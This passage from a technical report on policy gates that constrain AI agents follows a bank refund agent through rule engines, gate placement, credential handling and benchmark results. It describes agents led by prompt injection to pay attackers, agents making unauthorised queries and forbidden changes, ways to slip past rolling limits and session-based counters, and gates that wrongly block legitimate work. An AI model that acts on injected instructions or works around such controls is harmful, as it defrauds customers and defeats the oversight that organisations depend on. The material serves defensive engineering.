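Kaptein and colleagues have a general way to write both kinds. They call the sequence of an agent's steps a path, and use these symbols:

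| Symbol | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent and its registered details | Refund agent, version 12 |
| sᵢ = (τᵢ, d_in,ᵢ, d_out,ᵢ) | Step i: its type, input and output | Look up a payment, with its number and the record returned |
| Pᵢ = (s₁, …, sᵢ) | The path so far | Read the complaint, looked up the payment |
| s* | The proposed next action, which has no output yet | Refund $85 |
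| Σ | Facts shared across all the organisation's agents | Another agent has refunded this payment |
| πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) | The probability, from 0 to 1, that s* breaks policy j | 1 if approval is missing, otherwise 0 |
| vᵢ | The probability that s* breaks at least one policy | 1 if it breaks any rule |
| δ | The function that turns vᵢ into a decision | Pass, pause for a person, or block |
| B | The risk budget, or highest acceptable expected number of tasks that break a policy | 0.1 |

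The combined score is:

vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

where n is the number of policies. The organisation then tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the sum of the scores at the end of each task within B. With B at 0.1, a hundred tasks that each end with a score of 0.001 would use up the budget. Blocking everything would bring the sum to zero, but no work would get done.

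Ordinary access permissions are the special case in which πⱼ depends only on the agent and the type of action. For most rules, a gate can store a few running values, such as the number of steps and whether a clerk has approved, instead of the whole path.

The probabilities are the weak part. If ten policies each give a score of 0.1, the formula gives a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which might be high enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula is correct only if the policies' risks are independent. A new customer account may raise several scores for the same reason, and the total would then overstate the risk. No one yet has enough labelled records to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this, and the software they describe treats its scores as measures of severity.

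For payments, the bank is better off with rules that return only 0 or 1, which don't require anyone to estimate a probability. If an action breaks any rule, vᵢ is 1 and the gate blocks or holds the action. Otherwise, vᵢ is 0.

MI9 tracks sequences of events with finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as events arrive. In its example of a bank transfer, the machine starts in "idle" and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine moves to "accepting". Otherwise, it reports a violation. Each agent has its own machines, and checking an event takes time proportional to the number of patterns the system is tracking for that agent.

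The bank would have to hold the payment while this machine waits, or the approval could come after the money had gone. In MI9, Wang and colleagues chose to risk missing a violation rather than halt legitimate work by mistake when events arrive too far out of order. The bank should do the opposite for large payments, because wrongly delaying a refund does less harm than missing a violation.

### The refund agent's policy

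The bank would need to write its rule for issuing refunds in the language of a policy engine, a program that evaluates such rules.

```
RULE refund, version 7
OWNER head of payment operations

For each request to refund AMOUNT on PURCHASE to ACCOUNT, one at a time:

  if the refund pause is on                              -> BLOCK
  if any record needed below is missing                  -> BLOCK
  if AMOUNT is zero or less                              -> BLOCK
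  if ACCOUNT did not pay for PURCHASE                    -> BLOCK
  if AMOUNT + earlier refunds on PURCHASE > price paid   -> BLOCK
  if AMOUNT > $2,000                                     -> BLOCK

  if AMOUNT > $500 and no clerk has approved
     this exact request                                  -> HOLD for a clerk

  TOTAL = all refunds allowed in the last 10 minutes
  if TOTAL + AMOUNT > $25,000    -> BLOCK, turn the pause on, call a manager

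  otherwise: add AMOUNT to both running totals,
             use up the approval                         -> ALLOW

If the payment system confirms that a refund failed:
  subtract AMOUNT from both running totals
```

The agent is the first approver and the clerk is the second. Once the clerk approves a held request, the request starts again from the beginning. Staff handle refunds above $2,000 by hand.

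Several details keep requests from getting around the limits. Handling requests one at a time stops two simultaneous refunds from each using the last of the allowance. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying cycle, in which the monitor intercepts a call, works out the new state, and saves it only if the call goes ahead. A refund whose outcome is unknown stays in the totals, since it may have been paid. The approval works only once, as in NOMOS, so a retry needs a new one.

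NOMOS also uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, never the agent's claims. The bank should exclude customers' messages too, because the customer may be the fraudster. It must ignore a claim such as "Your manager has approved this" unless the approval system has a record of it.

The rolling limit should be well above the agent's normal total, which is $17,000 for 200 refunds in ten minutes. If refunds arrive at random and their sizes have a standard deviation of $85, the ten-minute total has a standard deviation of about $1,700, so a $25,000 limit is almost five standard deviations above normal. False alarms should be rare, except when complaints cluster, for instance after a retailer charges thousands of people twice.

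Here is an ordinary sequence that the gate allows:

| Time | Request | Total before the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | $85 on an $85 purchase | $16,900 | Allow |
| 10:00:03 | $640 on a $640 purchase | $16,900 | Hold for a clerk |
| 10:04:10 | The same $640, now approved | $17,150 | Allow, making the total $17,790 |

Now suppose that at 14:00 fraudsters who have made real purchases of $450 each start sending false complaints. The agent accepts the complaints and issues one $450 refund every three seconds in place of its normal ones. Each refund is within the purchase price and under $500, so it passes every check on a single refund. But each adds $450 to the rolling total while an old $85 refund drops out, so the total rises by $365 each time. After 21 refunds the total is $24,665. The twenty-second would bring it to $25,030, so the gate blocks it and turns on the pause.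 The bank has lost $9,450 in about a minute.

Without the pause, the gate would start allowing refunds again as old ones dropped out of the total, and the fraudsters could eventually take $25,000 every ten minutes, or $150,000 an hour.

More patient fraudsters could stay below the limit by taking just under $8,000 every ten minutes on top of normal refunds, or nearly $48,000 an hour. Adding an hourly limit helps because refund totals vary less, relative to their average, over longer periods. On the same assumptions, an hourly limit of about $122,000 would cause false alarms about as rarely and leave room for only $20,000 an hour in theft.

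### Rules that resist encoding

*interwhen* gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of policies that are hard to check. A more important example in finance is suitability, the requirement that an investment fit the client who buys it. Suitability depends on the client's goals, knowledge and ability to bear losses, and two competent advisers can disagree about it.

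A bank can encode some of the conditions an investment must meet to be suitable for a client. Its gate might block a recommendation if the client's risk assessment is more than a year old, if the product is riskier than the client has agreed to, or if the purchase would put more than a fifth of the client's savings into one product. An investment that passes these checks may still be unsuitable, so a person has to review it. A guardrail model can help rank cases for review. A hospital's gate can likewise check the dose, the renewal date and recorded allergies, while a clinician decides whether the patient still needs the medicine.

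Even a precise rule can produce a wrong decision if the system misreads the facts. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes a system that turns health insurance policies into rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A language model reads each claim, and Prolog then applies the rules. If the model misreads the treatment, Prolog applies the rules to the wrong treatment. Using coded fields from the claim form, where they exist, avoids relying on the model to read those facts.

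A rule against discrimination can be hard to encode because discrimination may appear only across many decisions, as with the cautious lending agent that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe. They simulated 200 such lending components. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 percentage points to 41, and no component ever failed its own check. The simulation itself caused this growth by making the components more cautious at each step.

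Rules about overall results, such as "keep the gap in approval rates between two groups below 5 points in the long run", are hard to fit into Schneider's theory. After one approval in one group and one refusal in the other, the gap is 100 points, but later decisions can repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. *Fairness Shields* (2024) avoids this problem by fixing a number of decisions, T, and a maximum gap, κ. The shield counts applicants and approvals in each group and changes decisions at the lowest expected cost so that the gap is no more than κ after T decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) offers a high probability instead of certainty in the short run, and adds a guarantee for the long run.

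*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) illustrates a drawback with an example in which, after 1,000 decisions, one group's acceptance rate is 50% and the other's is 35%. A shield that looks at both periods together could accept 72% of the second group in the next thousand decisions to compensate. This would improve the totals but do nothing for the people wrongly refused in the first thousand. The shield would also decide individual cases by group membership, which may itself be unlawful discrimination, and it would need data on each applicant's group, which a lender may not have.

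Using the gap as an alarm is more sensible. The limit has to allow for chance, because if two groups of 500 applicants both have a true approval rate of 50%, their observed rates will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 11% of the time. When a gap is too large or persistent to be due to chance, the bank can send new applications to human lenders, correct the score that caused the gap and reconsider the applicants it refused.

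## Building the gate and placing it in the system

The bank's refund rule works only if the gate has the correct price, account and refund history, and no refund can reach the payment system by another route. Both conditions depend on how the bank builds and places the gate.

### One refund, from proposal to ledger

Suppose a customer wants her money back on a $640 purchase and the model proposes the refund. The model may have misread her complaint or believed a lie in it, so the gate treats the tool call as a request and gets its facts elsewhere:

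| Step | What the gate does | What it must not take from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Receives the tool call before the payment system does | Whether the call needs a check |
| Identity | Reads the customer and the agent from signed tokens | Who is asking, and for whom |
| Facts | Looks up the price, the paying account and earlier refunds | The price, the account or a claim that somebody approved |
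| Decision | Applies the current rule | Which rule applies, or how risky the refund is |
| Enforcement | Sends the payment system the values it checked | A fresh copy of the request |
| Record | Logs the decision, then the payment system's answer | Whether the refund went through |

The login system issues the customer's token when she signs in, and the gate verifies its signature. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a discount rule to distinguish values in the token from values the model supplies. The rule reads the customer's membership tier from the token, so the model can't invent it, but it has to limit the order quantity because that comes from the model. In HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of another AWS article, a hospital's appointment agent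 may fetch a patient's record only if the patient number in the tool call matches the one in the token. The gate refused when the agent asked for someone else's record.

The facts a rule relies on are easier to get wrong. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, a rule can read the inputs of a tool call but can't look up a purchase in a ledger, according to AWS. Adding an input for the price paid wouldn't help, because the rule would then compare two numbers that both came from the model. AgentCore does let the bank run its own code before each call, and that code could fetch the price. The bank should also remove any input the model doesn't need to choose. If the refund tool has no input for an account and the payment system always pays the account that made the purchase, a fraudster can't get the model to name a different one. The purchase number still comes from the model, so the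 gate must check that the purchase belongs to the customer in the token.

Some payments do need a destination that the agent finds as it works. *Trident* (2026), a research design, gives the example of an agent that pays a caterer. The rule accepts only an account from the trusted vendor records, and the monitor tracks which tool, record and field supplied it. An account number from an email fails, however genuine it looks. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a looser rule that allows a transfer only to an account returned by a balance lookup within the past hour. This stops the agent from inventing an account number. But the agent also chooses whose balance to look up, so a fraudster might persuade it to look up the fraudster's account first.

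Once the gate allows the refund, it should send the request itself. If it only returned "allowed" to the agent's application, a fault or a hostile program there could change the amount from $640 to $6,400 before the request went out.

The gate logs its decision before sending a request and logs the result afterwards, which has to come from the payment system. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit states that the toolkit's log shows what an agent attempted and whether the gate allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. An auditor with only that log couldn't tell a paid refund from a failed one.

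### Five places for a gate

The bank could put its rule in the prompt, the agent's application, a gateway between the application and its tools, the component that holds the payment credentials, or the payment system. The delays below are rough estimates. Microsoft puts the time to evaluate its rules at less than 0.1 milliseconds and a network round trip at 1 to 10 milliseconds.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Added delay |
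|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, since it only instructs the model | Any action the model takes anyway | Almost none |
| Model's output, inside the application | Tool name, inputs and conversation | Actions that other code starts directly | Under 0.1 ms for fixed rules, or another model call for a guardrail model |
| Tool gateway | Complete tool calls from every agent behind it | Local tools and direct network connections | Rule check plus a network trip |
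| Credential holder | Every request that needs its key | Actions that need no key, or use another one | As for the gateway, plus fetching the key |
| Payment system | Every refund, including those from clerks and other programs | The conversation and what the agent read earlier | Usually small, as part of a transaction it already runs |

Listing what the agent may do in its prompt is useful because it reduces wasted requests, but the prompt isn't a gate. Microsoft points out that instructions in the prompt sit in the same stream of text as customers' messages and anything an attacker has written. In one of its own tests, Microsoft found a 26.67% violation rate when only the prompt stated the rules.

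Other places for the gate differ in how many routes they cover. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. By its analysis, a gateway for remote tools covers only one of them, and a check inside the application covers five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. It would detect that a program had opened a file or a connection, but could not identify which tool call or customer the action was for.

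They then replayed 15 fixed actions on working systems. With checks in both the application and a gateway, all seven tool calls passed through a check. The other eight actions, such as writing a file or connecting directly to the network, took effect without one. A kernel-level control checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The replayed actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the comparison relies on analysis of the designs.

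The programs in these tests were general-purpose agents. A refund agent doesn't need a command line, a file system or open access to the internet, and withholding them closes many of the routes without making the service worse for customers. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct outbound connections, both direct network actions failed.

### Why the gate should hold the credentials

Suppose the refund agent's application has the key to the payment system, and its developers have written it to check each refund with the gate first. If a bug, a forgotten script or a hostile instruction makes the application skip that check, the payment will still be valid, and the gate will have no record of it.

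If only the gate has the key, an application can still skip the gate and send a request, but the payment system will reject it. The bank then has to prove that only the gate has a working key, which is much less work than proving that the application checks with the gate before every request.

Anthropic reached a similar design for its own agents. It keeps their tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where Claude's code runs, and a proxy uses the tokens to call tools. Anthropic had considered giving the agents tokens with narrow permissions, but this assumes the company can predict what Claude could do with a limited token. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version in which a firewall adds the credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

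Such a gate protects only the keys it holds. Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, doesn't track or revoke an agent's credentials. An agent that received an email token for one task could still have it during the next and, if compromised, use it to send data out. The bank therefore has to search for old keys in configuration files and test systems, cancel them, and have the payment system accept the refund agent's requests only through the gate. It also needs to guard the gate, since anyone who takes it over can pay refunds.

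A few absolute limits belong in the payment system as well. It processes every refund, whether from the agent, a clerk or another source, so it is the best place to enforce "never refund more than the price paid". It can't detect whether the agent had just read another customer's records, so rules about the conversation have to stay in the gate. Duplicating the one check takes little extra work and guards against a mistake in the gate.

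### Policy engines

A policy engine keeps the gate's rules apart from the program code, so auditors can read them on their own. Cedar, which AWS created and gave to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), has a small language for this purpose. Part of the refund rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when {
  context.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.amountCents <= context.priceCents - context.refundedCents &&
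  context.account == context.payingAccount
};
```

The bank's own code would supply the price, the earlier refunds and the paying account. Cedar blocks a request unless some `permit` rule allows it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. AWS has proved both properties with automated reasoning. The order of the rules does not affect the decision.

Cedar ignores any rule it can't evaluate. A `permit` rule that depends on a missing fact therefore fails closed, like a precondition in NOMOS. But if a `forbid` rule depends on the missing fact, a more general permission could still let the refund through, so critical conditions should go in the `permit` rule.

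Cedar leaves out loops and stored data so that software can analyse the rules mathematically. The analysis finds rules that can never allow anything, rules that allow everything, and conflicts between rules, and it can compare two versions of the rules. In an AWS example, a shop blocked bulk discounts on limited-edition goods, then changed the rule to block them only when the order also exceeded 200 items. The new rule blocks fewer orders, although the added condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets the discount. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive.

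It can't check whether a rule does what its author meant, though. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is blocked. The rule in the article on the appointment agent is meant to block requests after 9 pm, but it tests whether the hour is greater than 21, so it starts blocking at 10 pm. Both rules are valid, so someone has to test them at the boundary.

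Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a more general engine with its own language, Rego. It can return a structured answer, such as "hold for a clerk" with the reasons, whereas Cedar returns only allow or deny. This suits a gate with several outcomes, but the added flexibility makes Rego rules harder to analyse. Microsoft notes that neither engine has a built-in way to determine when to run in an AI agent's loop, what information to collect or how to carry out the answer. Products such as AgentCore Policy and Microsoft's toolkit provide these functions.

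### Two products

AgentCore Policy has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It evaluates Cedar rules at a gateway between agents and tools, and blocks everything by default once the bank has attached the rules and turned on enforcement. It also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always block.

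Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so AWS built an extension called Dogwood for rules that depend on earlier actions. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), also an AWS repost, describes using it to stop an agent that keeps trading after exceeding its risk limit.

A Dogwood total covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. A new identifier starts a new total, and AWS warns that such a limit won't stop a determined caller. If each complaint has its own session, the rule can limit refunds on that complaint but can't enforce the bank's limit of $25,000 every ten minutes across all complaints. The payment system, or a counter that every session shares, has to keep that total. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that changing one of these rules ends the open sessions and that new ones start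 with an empty history. An update would therefore reset every running total.

Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April. It runs inside the agent's application or as a gateway, and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or a simpler format. If the toolkit hits an error while evaluating a rule, it blocks the action. Its most important difference from AgentCore is that, by default, it allows every action if a developer forgets to load any rules, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. The bank should turn on strict mode, which blocks any action that no rule allows.

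That spring the toolkit also couldn't connect one permitted action to the next, so it couldn't prevent leaks that take two permitted actions. Microsoft's later Agent Control Specification, a standard format for such controls, lets a rule depend on earlier actions, but the agent's application has to supply that history, so the rule is only as reliable as the application. Splitting the work between agents creates another gap, because one agent can read private data and another can send it out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a research system that tracks information as it passes between agents.

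Either product could serve as the bank's decision point. AgentCore has the safer default and needs less building, while Microsoft's toolkit runs on the bank's own servers and doesn't depend on one cloud provider. With either product, the bank still has to supply trusted facts, secure the payment key and track the overall total.

### Combining fixed rules with guardrail models

A guardrail model may catch manipulation that no fixed rule covers, but its results vary between runs. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) added a guardrail score to a Cedar rule and blocked anything that scored above 0.2 for violence. The rule blocked an English threat every time but blocked the same threat in Japanese in only three of four attempts, probably because the score hovered around 0.2.

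In the safest combination, the guardrail model can add restrictions but never lift them. The gate applies its fixed rules first, because they are fast and reject requests that should be refused whatever their score. The guardrail model then scores the remaining requests. The gate sends refunds with high scores to a clerk and otherwise follows the fixed rules' decision. Even if a fraudster fools the guardrail model completely, the bank is no worse off than it would be with fixed rules alone.

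In *ActGov* (2026), the model only fills in particular fields, such as where an input came from, and fixed rules use those fields to decide whether an action is safe. Like the health insurance system that uses Prolog, this design depends on the model reading the facts correctly, but a reviewer can at least find the field that was wrong.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines fixed checks of the facts with a decision model that must reach a set probability. It then returns feedback so the agent can correct its request. This helps when the agent has forgotten to look up a purchase, but it is riskier when a fraudster is in the conversation, because each explained refusal reveals something about the limits. The bank could explain missing information in full but give only a general refusal when a fraud check fails, and end the conversation after a few attempts.

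### Failing closed or open, action by action

A gate can lose its rules, its records or its guardrail model, and each loss affects actions differently. A single setting for the whole gate would be too crude. The bank and the hospital might choose the following:

| Action | Rules or records unavailable | Only the guardrail model unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Block | Allow small refunds under a lower total, and send the rest to a clerk |
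| Email a customer | Hold and send later | Send only a standard text |
| Renew a prescription | Send to a pharmacist | Send to a pharmacist |
| Show a patient's allergies to the treating doctor | Allow, log locally and review afterwards | Allow |
| Cancel a refund that hasn't left the bank | Allow | Allow |

The actions in the last two rows fail open. A doctor who can't see an allergy may prescribe the wrong drug, which is worse than letting someone already treating the patient view a record unchecked. Cancelling an unsent refund reduces the bank's exposure, and a broken gate shouldn't prevent that.

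Failing closed also makes configuration mistakes easy to notice. When Jinno wrote one guardrail rule to cover two model services, AgentCore couldn't evaluate it for one of them and blocked every request to that service, including harmless ones. Splitting the rule in two fixed the problem. A bank would want to discover such a mistake in log-only mode, AgentCore's equivalent of flag-only mode.

### Simultaneous and repeated requests

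Suppose two copies of the refund agent each propose a $400 refund on the same $640 purchase, and both requests reach the gate at the same moment. Neither check finds an earlier refund, and $400 is less than $640, so the gate approves both requests and the bank pays $800.

This can happen in any gate that checks a total, performs the action and only then updates the total. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) lists its steps in that order, so an engineer following them would need to add a lock. The bank's refund rule avoids the problem by handling requests one at a time. The gate can do this by checking the total and reserving the money in one database operation. It confirms that $400 is available and immediately marks it as spent, so only $240 is left for a second request.

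A large bank may run several copies of the gate. They can share one counter, which is exact but becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure, or the bank can divide the allowance among them. With four copies, each could allow $6,250 every ten minutes, and together they could never exceed $25,000. But a busy copy may then block valid refunds while the others have unused allowance.

If the payment system times out, the agent may retry by proposing the same refund again. The gate should derive an identifier from the complaint and the purchase and attach it to each request, so that the payment system can recognise the repeat and pay only once. The model shouldn't generate the identifier, because it might produce a new one for each attempt.

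### Human approval

The $640 refund is above the bank's $500 limit, so the gate holds it for a clerk. If the clerk's screen shows only the agent's summary and an "approve" button, the clerk is checking the model's account of the facts against itself. The screen should show:

- the amount, the price and the paying account, from the bank's records
- the customer's earlier refunds
- the complaint in the customer's own words
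- the agent's reason, labelled as the agent's
- the rule that held the refund
- what happens if the clerk refuses

Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and a request that nobody answers should expire without payment.

Approval requests must also go to the right person. In *Trident*, a tool call that no rule covers goes to the user, provided it doesn't break the system's basic rules. This makes sense for a personal assistant that spends its user's money. The refund agent's user is the customer, who may be committing fraud, so its requests must go to an employee. A rule that requires two approvals must also check that they come from two people. AWS warns that Dogwood can count approvals but can't check whether different people gave them.

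The bank's rule accepts an approval only once and only for one exact request, which is easy to get wrong. An AWS example rule for share sales requires an approval from the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. As written, it would let the agent make that sale twice within the hour. Another AWS example limits an approval to one transfer, but the approval expires only when the transfer completes, so two transfers sent at the same time could both pass. The bank should mark the approval as used in the same database operation that reserves the money.

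The number of approvals matters as much as the screen. The agent proposes 1,200 refunds an hour. If 1% need approval and each takes four minutes, approvals keep one clerk busy for 48 minutes of every hour. If 5% need approval, the bank needs at least four clerks. With fewer, a queue builds and clerks are likely to start approving without reading, which AWS calls approval fatigue. The bank can hire more clerks, raise the $500 limit or refuse more refunds automatically. Leaving the queue to one hurried clerk is the worst option, because the log would show human approval for refunds that nobody had examined.

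### Control over changes to the rules

The bank should store the rules where the agent's credentials don't give it access, because limits the agent can edit don't constrain it. NVIDIA takes this approach in OpenShell, its software for running agents, which separates the agent's sandbox from the layer that enforces the rules.

AWS has separate permissions for editing rules and for attaching them to a gateway, and the bank should guard the second as closely as the first. Someone who detached the rules, or switched the gateway from enforcement to log-only mode, would disable the gate without editing them.

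A signature lets the gate verify that the rules came from the bank's release process. The rule's owner and a second person approve version 8, the release system signs it with a key that neither the agent nor its developers hold, and the gate rejects anything without a valid signature. Version 6, which may have had a $5,000 limit, still has a valid signature, so the gate must not go back to an older version unless the bank has signed an order to do so. Each log entry should record the version the gate applied so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision.

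Before signing, the bank can run Cedar's comparison and ask for a further approval if the new version is more permissive. It should also reject rules that fail validation. Jinno's tutorial set AgentCore to ignore all validation findings, which is fine for an experiment but not for a payment system. Tightening a rule can be quicker than loosening it. For example, the bank might let one manager on duty cut the refund limit to $100 at once, but require the full process to raise it again.

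The agent's model shouldn't write new rules while the agent is running, even indirectly. When a tool call matches no rule, *Trident* doesn't use its rule-writing model to create one, because the agent's planner could then influence the policy by choosing what to request. A bank that uses a language model to draft rules should draft them before the agent starts, from the written policy alone, and have each rule's owner read the draft.

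Absolute prohibitions need protection from ordinary rule changes too. *Agentao* (2026), a design for running agents, checks its strictest prohibitions before any other rule, so a broad permission added later can't override them. Cedar's `forbid` rules have the same effect, as long as the facts they depend on are always present. The ban on changing a customer's refund account is a good candidate for such a rule because it depends only on the tool's name.

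## How well gates work in tests

Researchers mostly test gates on simulated work, because a bank can't let an agent break rules on real accounts just to test a gate. Two public benchmarks dominate. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy, and can change bookings and orders in a database. In AgentDojo, an agent does banking, travel and office tasks, and some of the material it reads contains hostile instructions.

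A gate can apply a wrong rule perfectly, and even a sound rule can stop the agent from doing much of its useful work. A single "effectiveness" score doesn't distinguish these problems.

### Applying the rule

Gates with fixed rules rarely misapply them. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, controlled a group of agents that searched US drug-label data for links between medicines and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query the data. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials with only written instructions, and none with the gate. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without the gate. The gate increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

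Yu and colleagues tested their gate, NOMOS, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. In 240 runs the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password, and the gate blocked every such call.

Guardrail models can also do well when they have all the facts. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gave the same complete rules and facts to a logic engine, a simpler program and a language model, and each judged 20 of 20 cases correctly. The researchers had designed the cases alongside the rules, so the result confirms that the software works but is weak evidence of its error rate in real use. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes an agent that writes and runs code to check another agent's actions. Its reported accuracy was over 98% on access control for healthcare agents but lower, at over 83%, on the safety of web agents.

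A gate can fail when it relies on incomplete facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 τ²-bench conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. In some conversations, a language model checked each proposed change to the database. Without a check, the agents made a change in 11.1% of conversations where the right response was to make none. None of the gates reduced this rate significantly.

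The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, it didn't receive the fact that an order was still pending, which began at character 950. It rejected a proper change to that order five times, and the change was never made. Im traced only a few conversations this closely, so the missing text may not explain the overall result. Two of the three designs also let a change through after the checker's final rejection, so only the third was fully a gate.

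### Whether the rule was right

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give the clearest evidence on this. They wrote four rules for the airline in τ²-bench and ran an agent based on GPT-4o mini with and without them. The share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. They then compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task:

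| Rule | Calls blocked | Blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Charge correctly for bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Across the four rules, 80% of the blocks were correct, but that average hides the baggage rule's poor results. The gate applied that rule exactly as written, yet 40 of the rule's 42 blocks stopped legitimate work.

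The cancellation rule was particularly useful when customers lied, because the gate checked the booking record instead of relying on what the customer said. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a refund the policy doesn't allow. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gate, and in at most one of 16 without it.

Even a correct block doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

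When a policy is ambiguous, a gate's measured benefit can depend on how the policy is read. The airline's staff must get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking, but the policy doesn't make clear whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the ungated agent's changes broke the rules if each change needs its own confirmation, and 36.8% if one confirmation covers them all. With the gate, the rate was 2.6% on either reading.

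The same gate blocked every flight change on a basic-economy booking, although the policy lets those customers upgrade their cabin. The independent rules that scored the gate contained the same mistake, so the mistake didn't show up in the score. Yu and colleagues found it by having another language model review the refusals and then checking the transcripts themselves.

A rule can also be too weak. Their banking rule allowed payments to anyone the customer had named or already paid. In 8 of 288 runs under attack, the agent responded to a hostile instruction by paying someone in the customer's transaction history. With a different model, the agent did this in 11 of 140 runs and paid out $41,250 in total. Four payments of $10,000 made up $40,000 of that, in a task where the customer had only asked a question. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker received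 nothing, but a bank would still have to explain the payments to its customer.

People disagree about compliance too. Im and a colleague separately judged whether the agent had followed the policy in 120 conversations, and agreed on 65% of them. After they settled on clearer criteria, they agreed on 74%.

Im also gave these conversations to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than the agents ran on. Given the policy, it caught all 11 conversations with a forbidden change, but it also failed 40 of the 55 that the human judges considered fully correct. Without the policy, it wrongly failed only 11 of the 55 but missed six of the forbidden changes. The model was judging finished conversations, but a gate that rejected correct work as often as it did with the policy would stop most proper work.

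### The cost in completed tasks

The effect of gates on useful work varies widely. The table compares agents without and with a gate. For the AgentDojo rows, the last column counts tasks completed without an attack.

| Test | Agent's model | Rule-breaking changes or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
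| Shop, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| AgentDojo travel, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| AgentDojo banking, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| AgentDojo email and files, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| AgentDojo team chat, Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
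| All of AgentDojo, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |

The airline agent completed more tasks with a gate because of how τ²-bench scores tasks. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, which already counts as a failure. Blocking it gives the agent another chance. In the shop, many violations did not affect the score. Of the 239 conversations that the ungated agent passed, 52 contained a violation.

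The airline's gate also cut the number of changes the agent carried out from 353 to 116. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two-thirds of the changes made without the gate broke the rules, but a falling violation rate should always be read together with the amount of work done.

The team-chat result is very poor. The rule allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. But for ordinary requests, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to find the link by reading the chat. An attacker's link also appears in the chat, so the rule can't separate the two. The banking gate had the same problem when a bill's account number appeared only in the bill.

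By this reasoning, a refund agent should lose little work, because the bank's own records identify the account that paid. A hospital's prescription agent should also lose little if the patient's record already names the medicine and the pharmacy. But the experiments included neither kind of agent, and Yu and colleagues say they have not tested whether their explanation predicts results for new kinds of work.

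CaMeL, an earlier design, makes the agent write its program of actions before it reads any untrusted material, so the material can't change the plan. Yu and colleagues cite a drop of 3 to 32 percentage points in the share of tasks completed, depending on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, adds that the agent needs a full description of what each tool returns, because it has to write code for results it hasn't seen. A company has to write those descriptions once for each set of tools, which is a modest job.

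AgentDojo's scores can make defences look worse than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in one task the hostile text replaces the bill the agent should pay, so no defence could complete the task. The benchmark can also count an attack as successful when the agent attempts the harmful calls, even if a gate blocks them all. Correcting for this lowers FORGE's attack success rate from 0.9% to 0.2%.

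### Delay

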